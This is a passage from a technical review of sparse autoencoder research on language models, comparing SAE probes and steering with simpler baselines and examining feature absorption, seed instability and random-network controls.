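The strongest reported success for SAE probes comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personally identifiable information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Companies have good reason to train such probes on synthetic data, because the real examples contain customers' private details. Goodfire reports that SAE probes generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. DeepMind's team had predicted this advantage but failed to find it.

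In its marketing, Goodfire also says that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than using a language model as a judge, with comparable performance. But probes in general offer this kind of saving, and a linear probe would cost even less because it doesn't need the SAE's encoder. Goodfire also claims an advantage on noisy and non-English data. If much of the improvement came from such data, SAE probes may be no better on clean English text.

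Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, but its staff have not claimed that SAEs always do better. According to notes for an interview with them on the podcast Latent Space, classifiers on raw activations sometimes outperform SAE latents at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. The Rakuten result is therefore best taken as evidence that SAE probes can do better under some conditions, even on a kind of task where they sometimes do worse.

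### AxBench: steering towards 500 concepts

A method can be good at detecting a concept but bad at steering towards it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on both tasks with the same concepts.

AxBench used two layers each from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing it, and the Gemma models wrote 72 ordinary responses without it. The detection test also included difficult negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

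On detection, difference-in-means (the difference between average activations with and without the concept) had an average AUROC of 0.942. A linear probe scored 0.940 and the SAE latents only 0.695. But when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the SAE score rose to 0.917. Most of the SAEs' disadvantage therefore came from using the wrong latent. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the test may mostly measure how well a method recognises a concept's typical vocabulary.

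For steering, each method tried to make the model bring up the concept while it followed ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), whether it answered the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with two ratings of 2 and one of 1 gets 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by repeating the name of the concept until the text becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one using five instructions, and reported the score on five others.

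The table shows the average scores over all four layers.

| Method | Labelled examples per concept | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 72 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 144 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | none | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 144 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.098 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put this instruction before the user's request. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction that is good for both detection and steering.

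Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin. Among methods that add a direction to the activations, difference-in-means had a modest lead over the SAE latents, beating them on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but steered worse than the SAE. Using labels to choose the SAE latent greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. Apparently, the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering.

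Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs' poor results were partly due to the descriptions from Neuronpedia, which often refer to particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Some descriptions are also wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If AxBench had included this latent, the judge would have scored responses on whether they included researchers, so a response about Italy would have scored low even if the steering had worked perfectly.

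### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Several replies to AxBench argued that SAEs would steer well if researchers picked better latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished latents that respond to something in the input from latents that influence the output. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately has no useful effect, and turning it up further makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Turning up a later-layer latent for hair makes the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

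To tell the two kinds apart, Arad and colleagues first worked out which 20 tokens a latent's direction promotes most, using the matrix that converts the model's final activation into scores for the next token. They then gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turned the latent up strongly. The output score is high if this makes one of the 20 tokens very likely to come next. Calculating it takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept. High output scores occurred mostly in later layers, and few latents both had a high output score and fired mainly on the tokens they promote.

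They tested this on Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's concepts. When they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported for SAEs. The new scores are close to AxBench's results for ReFT-r1 (0.630 and 0.401) and LoRA (0.602 and 0.580), but still far below prompting, which scored 1.07 at both layers.

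Much of the nearly threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report did not come from choosing latents. When they repeated the AxBench experiment without any filter, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. The filter nearly doubled the layer 20 score but raised the layer 31 score by only about a fifth. They suggest that the rest of the improvement came from using different instructions or from instability in the judge. If repeating the experiment can more than double a score, AxBench results from different studies are hard to compare unless the differences are large.

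Each AxBench concept comes with one latent, so the filter also seems to drop a concept from the average when its latent has a low output score. ReFT-r1 and LoRA had to steer towards all 500 concepts. The filtered score therefore shows how well SAEs steer when they have a suitable latent. Someone who needs a particular concept may find that its latent fails the filter, but they could still try difference-in-means or prompting.

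### Are readable latents better for steering?

People usually choose latents for steering by reading their descriptions, which assumes that a readable latent is also effective. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they calculated an auto-interpretability score and an average steering score, using AxBench's method on 100 latents.

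They then compared every pair of SAEs. The SAE with the higher auto-interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would mean the rankings agree completely). The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 latents active per token, but there was no clear relationship among the least sparse. An SAE's auto-interpretability score therefore only weakly predicts how well it steers.

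Wang, Hu and colleagues also proposed their own way to choose latents for steering. They turn up each latent, measure how much this changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and select as candidates the latents that cause the largest changes in either direction. Like the output score, this requires no labels. Average steering scores for the three models rose from 0.13–0.17 without selection to 0.29–0.40, compared with 0.23–0.29 with the output score of Arad and colleagues. However, they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so the scores would probably be lower on new concepts.

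After selection, an SAE's auto-interpretability score no longer predicted how much its steering had improved (correlation −0.07). Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents. Their data don't quite show this, because they compared whole SAEs rather than individual latents and measured percentage improvement rather than the final score. Since an SAE that already steered fairly well has less room to improve, the correlation could disappear even if interpretable latents were better for steering.

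Combining more latents does not reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents and found that steering did not improve steadily with any of them as more top-ranked latents were added. Beyond some number, latents with little effect or the wrong effect began to outweigh the useful ones.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

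Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with human-written labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag each question with its topics. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

They treated each latent as a simple classifier that predicts a tag whenever the latent fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They calculated how well the predictions matched the actual tags for each latent-tag pair. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents and scored the responses by AxBench's method, with the tag as the concept.

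In several forums, the average score was about as high as the one AxBench had reported for LoRA. Prompting was still better overall, but the latents came close to it on whether the concept appeared in the response, so most of the tags must have described the latents' effects correctly. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that removing the output score from their procedure made little difference. Latents that matched a tag in existing posts usually also made the model write about that topic, even though the matching process didn't test this.

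Jørgensen and Hansen's result is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what Gemma Scope latents can do. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can match fine-tuning, because they kept the 50 latents and tags that fitted best, whereas the LoRA score comes from concepts that AxBench sampled without regard to how well any method handled them. Tags such as "baseball" are also simpler than many Neuronpedia descriptions. Prompting scored higher on the tags too, and LoRA might have done so if they had trained it on them.

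AxBench's LoRA score may also be too low. Wu and colleagues reported about 0.64 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper, tried four training rates for each concept and reported 0.914 for LoRA on the same model, using the benchmark's judge and original prompts. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that better tuning can help the baselines as much as it helps SAEs.

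The judge is another source of uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that clearly matched the tag but received a concept rating of 0. They asked a small group of Danish students to rate some responses, and the students generally gave higher scores than the judge on some of the ratings. The researchers found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

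Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research, for checking whether a latent's label is correct. Similarly, *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) steers models with ordinary directions and uses SAEs only to help interpret them.

### Does using labels give up the advantage of SAEs?

SAEs were supposed to provide steering directions without labelled examples. If researchers need labels to find a good latent, they could use the same labels to calculate a difference-in-means direction without training an SAE.

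This objection applies to some of the replies more than others. The selection methods of Arad and colleagues and of Wang, Hu and colleagues use no labelled examples, so they keep the original advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure depends on labels, and they also adjusted its settings using steering results from seven of the forums. They held out the other four forums and one of the two layers, so overfitting probably doesn't explain their results. But they did not try difference-in-means on the Stack Exchange tags, which would have shown whether the SAE added anything.

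AxBench directly compares difference-in-means with SAE latents, using the same 144 labelled examples per concept. Difference-in-means scored higher on both detection (0.942 against 0.917) and steering (0.239 against 0.157). The steering result is not conclusive, because the latents were chosen by how well they detect a concept, which is now known to be a poor way to find ones that steer. A fairer test would use the labels to find several candidate latents, pick among them by output score, and compare the result with difference-in-means on the same concepts.

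An SAE still has an advantage when labels are available, because one SAE can be used for any number of concepts. The compute needed to train it therefore matters less to someone who needs thousands of concepts. An SAE should also be less affected by noise in a small set of examples, because the labels only have to identify a latent, whereas difference-in-means uses them to calculate every entry of the direction. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on scarce data for this reason, but did not find the benefit.

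But labelled examples are now very cheap for any concept a person can describe. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each example that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so 144 examples would cost less than a cent. Avoiding labels therefore saves almost nothing for concepts like baseball. Avoiding them could matter more where synthetic examples are a poor substitute for real ones, as they were at Rakuten, where Goodfire reports its success.

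### Unlearning

Researchers have also tried using SAEs for unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, who held latents related to bioweapons at fixed values while the model ran. This removed the model's knowledge of the subject less effectively than existing methods. Unlearning may be especially hard for SAEs because turning off one latent leaves behind any knowledge represented in other latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

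### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main results. Where a study tested several simple methods, the table shows the strongest one. Detection scores are AUROC, and steering scores use AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

| Study | Task | Baseline | Winner | Margin | Labels the SAE method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Classifying texts by the last token | Best of five ordinary probes | Baseline | SAE probes ahead on 2.2% of datasets | Same as baseline |
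| Kantamneni and colleagues | Classifying texts by all tokens | Ordinary probes, including one that weights tokens | Baseline | SAE probes ahead on 8.7% of datasets | Same as baseline |
| Anthropic | Detecting misuse of biology | Max-pooled raw activations | Roughly a tie | SAE similar or slightly better | Same as baseline |
| Goodfire | Detecting personal data | Other probes | SAE | "Much better" on real data | Synthetic examples |
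| Wu and colleagues | Detecting 500 concepts per layer | Difference-in-means | Baseline | 0.942 against 0.695, or 0.917 with labels | None, or 144 per concept |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering towards the same concepts | Prompting | Baseline | 0.894 against 0.165 | None |
| Arad and colleagues | Steering with filtered latents, layer 20 | Prompting | Baseline | 1.075 against 0.546 | None |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Steering towards Stack Exchange tags | Prompting | Baseline | SAE close to AxBench's LoRA score | Tags with at least 50 posts each |
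| Farrell, Lau and Conmy | Unlearning bioweapons knowledge | Existing unlearning methods | Baseline | SAE less effective | Not compared |

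## Are the weaknesses fixable, or is the method itself at fault?

SAEs did worse than simpler methods in most comparisons, but those comparisons don't show why. Better training might fix the problem, but more data and larger dictionaries won't help if the fault lies in the training objective or in the assumption that a model's features are single directions. Researchers have traced several weaknesses to likely causes and tried to fix some of them.

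### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" for cases where a specific latent fires in place of a general one. They studied latents for a word's first letter, which anyone can check.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and the word "short" as a direction t, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. To keep the example simple, let the activation x be s + t for "short" and just s for other words that start with S. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct all of these words perfectly in two ways:

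- Without absorption, latent 1 computes x · s and has direction s, while latent 2 computes x · t and has direction t. On "short", both latents equal 1 and the decoder returns s + t.
- With absorption, latent 1 computes x · (s − t) and still has direction s, while latent 2 computes x · t but has direction s + t. On "short", latent 1 is 1 − 1 = 0 and latent 2 is 1, so the decoder again returns s + t.

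If the penalty is the sum of the latents, it is 2 for "short" without absorption and 1 with it. For other S words, it is 1 either way. Since the reconstruction is perfect in both cases, training favours absorption.

Chanin and colleagues proved this for intermediate cases too. Here δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If a share p of tokens have both features and a share q have only "starts with S", the average penalty is p(2 − δ) + q, which falls steadily as δ grows. Their proof lets the direction of latent 2 be longer than 1. SAEs usually fix that length at 1, so latent 2 would need a value of √2 to reconstruct "short", giving a penalty of about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

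An experiment on artificial data agreed with the proof. The data had four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, and the SAE had four latents. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one). Superposition and a shortage of latents can't be the cause, since the experiment had neither. Absorption was milder when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

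Chanin and colleagues found a real example in Gemma 2 2B. One Gemma Scope latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Turning it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than turning off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, turning it off no longer had a significant effect.

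Someone who reads only the passages where the "starts with S" latent fires would not notice the S words it misses. A latent for deception could also miss some cases, which would make it unreliable for detecting deception.

Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and some TopK SAEs. TopK has no penalty on the latents' values, but absorption still helps the SAE because it frees one of the k places for another latent. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. Less sparse SAEs missed fewer S words but fired on more words that were not S words, so adjusting the size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

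These measurements are probably too low, because they count only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly replaces it. They also stop at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because after that the model has moved the spelling information to another token, and turning off latents on the original token has little effect. *SAEBench* avoids this limit by checking which latents supply the first-letter direction, without turning any off.

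### Splitting, and the lack of a single dictionary

Feature splitting can be harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to find, and a person can add them together. Splitting is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a complete list of the model's concepts, because the list changes with the size of the dictionary.

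Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs approach one correct list of units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They used eight GPT-2 Small SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

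If adding a latent from the larger SAE improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it made the reconstruction worse, the combined SAE was probably representing the same thing twice, and the researchers could replace the smaller SAE's corresponding latents with the new one instead. Both kinds of latent were common, so larger SAEs add concepts that smaller ones miss, but they also use many latents to describe old concepts in a different way.

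Some of those latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the combined latents even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

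They then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and prominent figures, among others. The parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs.

This shows that a latent's direction can be close to a sum of other directions, but not which level the model uses. The word vector for "queen" is also roughly a sum of factors such as royal and female, yet "queen" is a word in its own right. A model might use both an Einstein feature and a scientist feature.

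Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. That is reasonable for tasks with a score, such as classification. It doesn't help someone who wants to prove that a model has no dangerous concept, because they have no score to choose a dictionary by.

### Different latents from different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found similar disagreement in three language models and several kinds of SAE.

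ReLU SAEs with the sum-of-values penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU SAEs in 2023, which may partly explain why they found good agreement between two small transformers, but they measured agreement differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

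How much this instability matters depends on what the unstable latents do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the chance that each latent would reappear in another training run. The stable latents accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most fired rarely, on particular spellings or other surface forms.

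A researcher could therefore train several SAEs and keep only the latents that recur. But the dangerous concepts that safety researchers want to find may also be rare, so this filter could remove them.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable latents can be more reproducible than their members. In artificial data where some features occupied several dimensions, different runs found the same small region of the space but divided it into different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that SAEs can behave similarly without reproducing the same features.

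### Latents that fire too often

Google DeepMind's frequency penalty is the most direct fix for this fault, but it could make absorption worse. A general latent fires less often when more specific latents replace it on some tokens, and the frequency penalty rewards this more than the standard penalty does.

Suppose a general latent should fire on 20% of tokens, and a specific latent fires on a quarter of those, or 5% of all tokens. Full absorption would reduce the general latent's firing rate to 15%. The standard penalty, proportional to the sum of the firing rates, would fall from 0.25 to 0.20, a drop of a fifth. With ω₀ = 0.1, DeepMind's penalty would fall from 0.675 to 0.45, a drop of a third. Because the repair rewards absorption proportionally more in this example, a fair test of it should measure absorption as well as the number of frequent latents.

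### Reconstruction error

Adrià Garriga-Alonso estimates that SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations. Korznikov and colleagues found similar values for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, which explained between 81% and 89% in three layers of two models. These SAEs had at least 73,728 latents, with about 160 active on each token.

Some of this error comes from missing concepts. When Leask and colleagues added new latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, reconstruction improved on average at each step up to 12,288 latents. A larger dictionary can fix that part of the error, but it takes more compute as it grows. Chanin and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues, which found that some of the error can't be decomposed linearly. If so, adding more directions may never remove all of it.

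Researchers can work around the error when they trace how a model produces an answer. Marks and colleagues add the difference between the activation and its reconstruction back in as an extra "error node", so the model runs exactly as before. They can then check how much the answer depends on this node. If the answer depends heavily on the node, the SAE has missed something relevant, although the check doesn't explain what. According to agarriga, Anthropic used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, its large study of how a model produces its answers.

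### Would a random SAE do as well?

SAEs trained on random networks, and SAEs that are themselves partly random, get near-normal scores. This calls into question even whether SAEs find real features, which is taken for granted when absorption and splitting are described as failures to divide those features properly.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with several randomised versions. For one version, they drew new weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and for another, they kept the trained token vectors but randomised the layers. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise for every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

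For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched the tokens where the latent fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control was close to chance. The scores differed more clearly in the smallest models, as Bricken and colleagues had found for their one-layer model.

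One explanation, suggested by the control, is that a random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time. An SAE can then learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues point out that random layers can also preserve sparse structure in their input. If x = Dz and a layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is (WD)z, which has the same sparse z and a new dictionary, WD. Data even became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a small random network with a nonlinearity.

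The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens each latent responded to. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models still responded mostly to one or a few tokens.

Garriga-Alonso replies that the study mostly shows that automatic interpretation is still poor, and expects it to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. The results support the first point, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But more specific descriptions won't fix the score by themselves. "Fires on the word *table*" is already specific, and it would deserve a high score in a random network too. The score also needs to account for how abstract the latent is.

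Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of their restricted SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at random values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can turn by at most 37 degrees from their random starting points.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that decide which inputs activate each latent stay random, apart from its threshold.

The table shows layer 12 results for BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token separately. Probing scores are the accuracy of probes that use one or five latents, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example moving Paris to Japan in the model's output while keeping French as the language spoken there.

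| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the restricted SAEs match the fully trained one, but they take the probing score from the frozen decoder and the causal editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single restricted SAE does well on every measure. Across all the layers, models and designs they tested, the fully trained SAEs had significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, probing scores in 21 and causal editing scores in 20. These comparisons used only three training runs each, which makes real differences hard to detect.

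The two decoder restrictions are also a weak test of interpretability and probing. Both scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained. Freezing the encoder is a better test, and the SAE with a frozen encoder did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for auto-interpretability, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

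Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 37 degrees of any particular feature, and conclude that the soft-frozen decoder's latents can't match the model's features. But a direction that turns by 37 degrees can have a learned component of 0.6 alongside a random one of 0.8. The random components of different latents point in unrelated directions, so they may interfere fairly little. The decoder's high causal editing score therefore doesn't show that random directions are enough.

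An SAE with random directions achieves most of the probing accuracy of a trained one, probably because, for almost any concept, some of its 73,728 latents match by chance. Small differences on probing tests are therefore weak evidence that one SAE design has found more of the model's features than another.

In what appears to be an earlier abstract of their study, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the later text, they instead describe the findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The later wording fits the evidence on real models better. But blaming the metrics also weakens the case for SAEs, because much of the evidence that SAEs worked came from the same metrics.

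### Repairs tested on known features

Artificial data avoids this difficulty because researchers know the right answer. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Unlike most earlier artificial data, it includes features that tend to occur together and features arranged in trees, where a feature can occur only when its parent does. An average input has 34 active features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

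The best-known fix for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its training loss adds up several losses. The first uses only a small group of latents at the start of the dictionary, the next uses a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without using later latents.

In the earlier example, suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is only in the second. If absorption occurs and the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the second group uses one fewer active latent, but the first group can't reconstruct the s part of the activation, so its error rises. Whether absorption still lowers the total loss depends on how much weight each group's loss has, so the change discourages absorption without ruling it out.

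Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents. When each latent was treated as a detector for its closest true feature, the average F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Matryoshka SAEs also matched the true directions best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. SAEBench had already shown the same pattern in real models. This is good evidence that the Matryoshka design improves more than the score it targets.

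It still performs worse than simpler methods. Linear probes trained on the same artificial activations had an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of labels, but the result reproduces the finding of Kantamneni and colleagues in a setting where every feature is a direction, so curved or otherwise complicated features aren't needed to explain the gap.

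Korznikov and colleagues also ran Matryoshka SAEs on SynthSAEBench and got the opposite ranking. They measured how closely each true direction matched its nearest latent. With 100 active latents, the average similarity was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka was also last with 20 active latents.

The studies used different measures and settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to a different true direction, tested 15 to 45 active latents, and did not include the ordinary TopK SAE that did best for Korznikov and colleagues. They also report that Matryoshka SAEs have dead latents when few latents are active, and that an extra training loss reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. None of this fully explains why the ranking of Matryoshka and BatchTopK reverses between the studies. Until that is explained, anyone claiming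 that Matryoshka SAEs are better at finding features needs to specify the settings.

Another natural repair is a more powerful encoder, since an ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one step. Matching Pursuit SAEs instead pick the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left. On SynthSAEBench, they had the lowest reconstruction error but poor latents. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved but the latents got worse. The SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the activation. A repair that targets reconstruction error can therefore make an SAE less useful for interpretation.

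This doesn't rule out better encoders in general. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a solver given the true directions did very well on artificial data, so the main difficulty may be learning the directions.

Other designs build the relations between features into the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges latents in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a unit several directions instead of one. Both measure absorption with the first-letter task. The subspace study also tests families of related concepts, which is useful because a design could do well on spelling and still have gaps in more important concepts.

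The benchmarks used to compare SAEs also need testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds two kinds of SAE to the comparison: some damaged on purpose, for example by shuffling their directions, and a perfect one that uses 4,096 of the true directions and their exact values. A good benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last. Although researchers can't build the perfect SAE for a real model, they can stop using any benchmark that fails this test on artificial data.

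So far, the repairs have improved internal scores more clearly than performance on practical tasks. DeepMind's detection experiment and AxBench both used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, not Matryoshka SAEs. Repeating them with Matryoshka SAEs would show whether reducing absorption improves detection and steering.

### Are features single directions?

Most of these repairs still assume that each feature is a single direction, but some features may have a different shape. Leask and colleagues mention an example from Engels and colleagues, who found a group of GPT-2 latents whose combined reconstructions of the days of the week form a circle. A circle suits the days because Sunday is next to Monday, but it needs two dimensions.

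An SAE can still reconstruct a circle, for example by giving each day of the week its own latent, with only one active at a time. Each latent would be easy to describe, but the list of latents wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. That information is in the angles between the latents' directions, which people don't look at when they read one latent at a time.

The problem is worse for a quantity that varies continuously around a circle, such as the time of day. An SAE could cover the circle with 12 latents or with 48, and a slightly rotated set would work just as well. SAEs with different sizes or seeds would then learn different latents, even though they had all found the same circle. This matches what Gerasimov and colleagues observed with multi-dimensional features in artificial data. Splitting and seed instability may therefore result partly from forcing such features into single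 directions.

Features could also be positions inside a shape with corners. A transformer's attention step averages vectors from earlier tokens, using weights that add up to 1, so each result lies between those vectors. Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this averaging creates such shapes in the model's activations, an idea they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A concept would then be a mixture of typical examples, and moving further in one direction would not simply strengthen it.

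Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the main bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, because SAEs fail even on data made entirely of single directions. Their results show that the design is at fault, but they can't show that features in real models are single directions. Both problems could be present in real models, since even an SAE that recovered single directions perfectly might describe a circular feature badly.

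The problem with the sparsity objective also goes deeper than a badly chosen setting. Absorption and combined latents such as "blue square" can lower the loss, so an SAE that minimises it better may have more of them. Korznikov and colleagues add that mathematicians already knew dictionary learning to be computationally hard in general and that it can have more than one solution under weak conditions. Better training alone is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the objective has to change, as it does in Matryoshka SAEs.

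Garriga-Alonso accepts many of the criticisms but thinks researchers have overcorrected. He considers SAEs the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, even though they did not help in his own research on small recurrent networks. He notes that a good portion of latents are interpretable and that, for many simple concepts, there is a latent that predicts the concept well. He suggests using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, training that choice by reinforcement learning, and repeatedly adding latents and discarding the ones that don't help. He also thinks SAEs might start working once researchers find a better account of how models represent concepts. Lee Sharkey, whose group helped start the revival, also had doubts about the current account, but his group responded by switching from SAEs to decomposing the model's weights.

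Garriga-Alonso's position is plausible, because several faults have a known cause and at least one has a promising repair. But his list mixes changes to the training method with a change to the theory of features, and these need different evidence. To separate them, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building artificial datasets with single directions, curved features or Minkowski shapes, training the same SAEs on each, and seeing which dataset best reproduces how SAEs behave on real models. If single directions fit best, improving the current kind of SAE makes sense. If another geometry fits better, researchers should replace the dictionary of single directions before working further on its training.

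## Are sparse autoencoders better at finding what nobody was looking for?

The comparisons of detection and steering all started from a concept that somebody had already named. Peng and colleagues think this is why SAEs did so badly in them. In a position paper that first appeared in June 2025 and was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. If they are right, most of the negative results have little bearing on the uses SAEs are best suited to.

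### Known and unknown concepts

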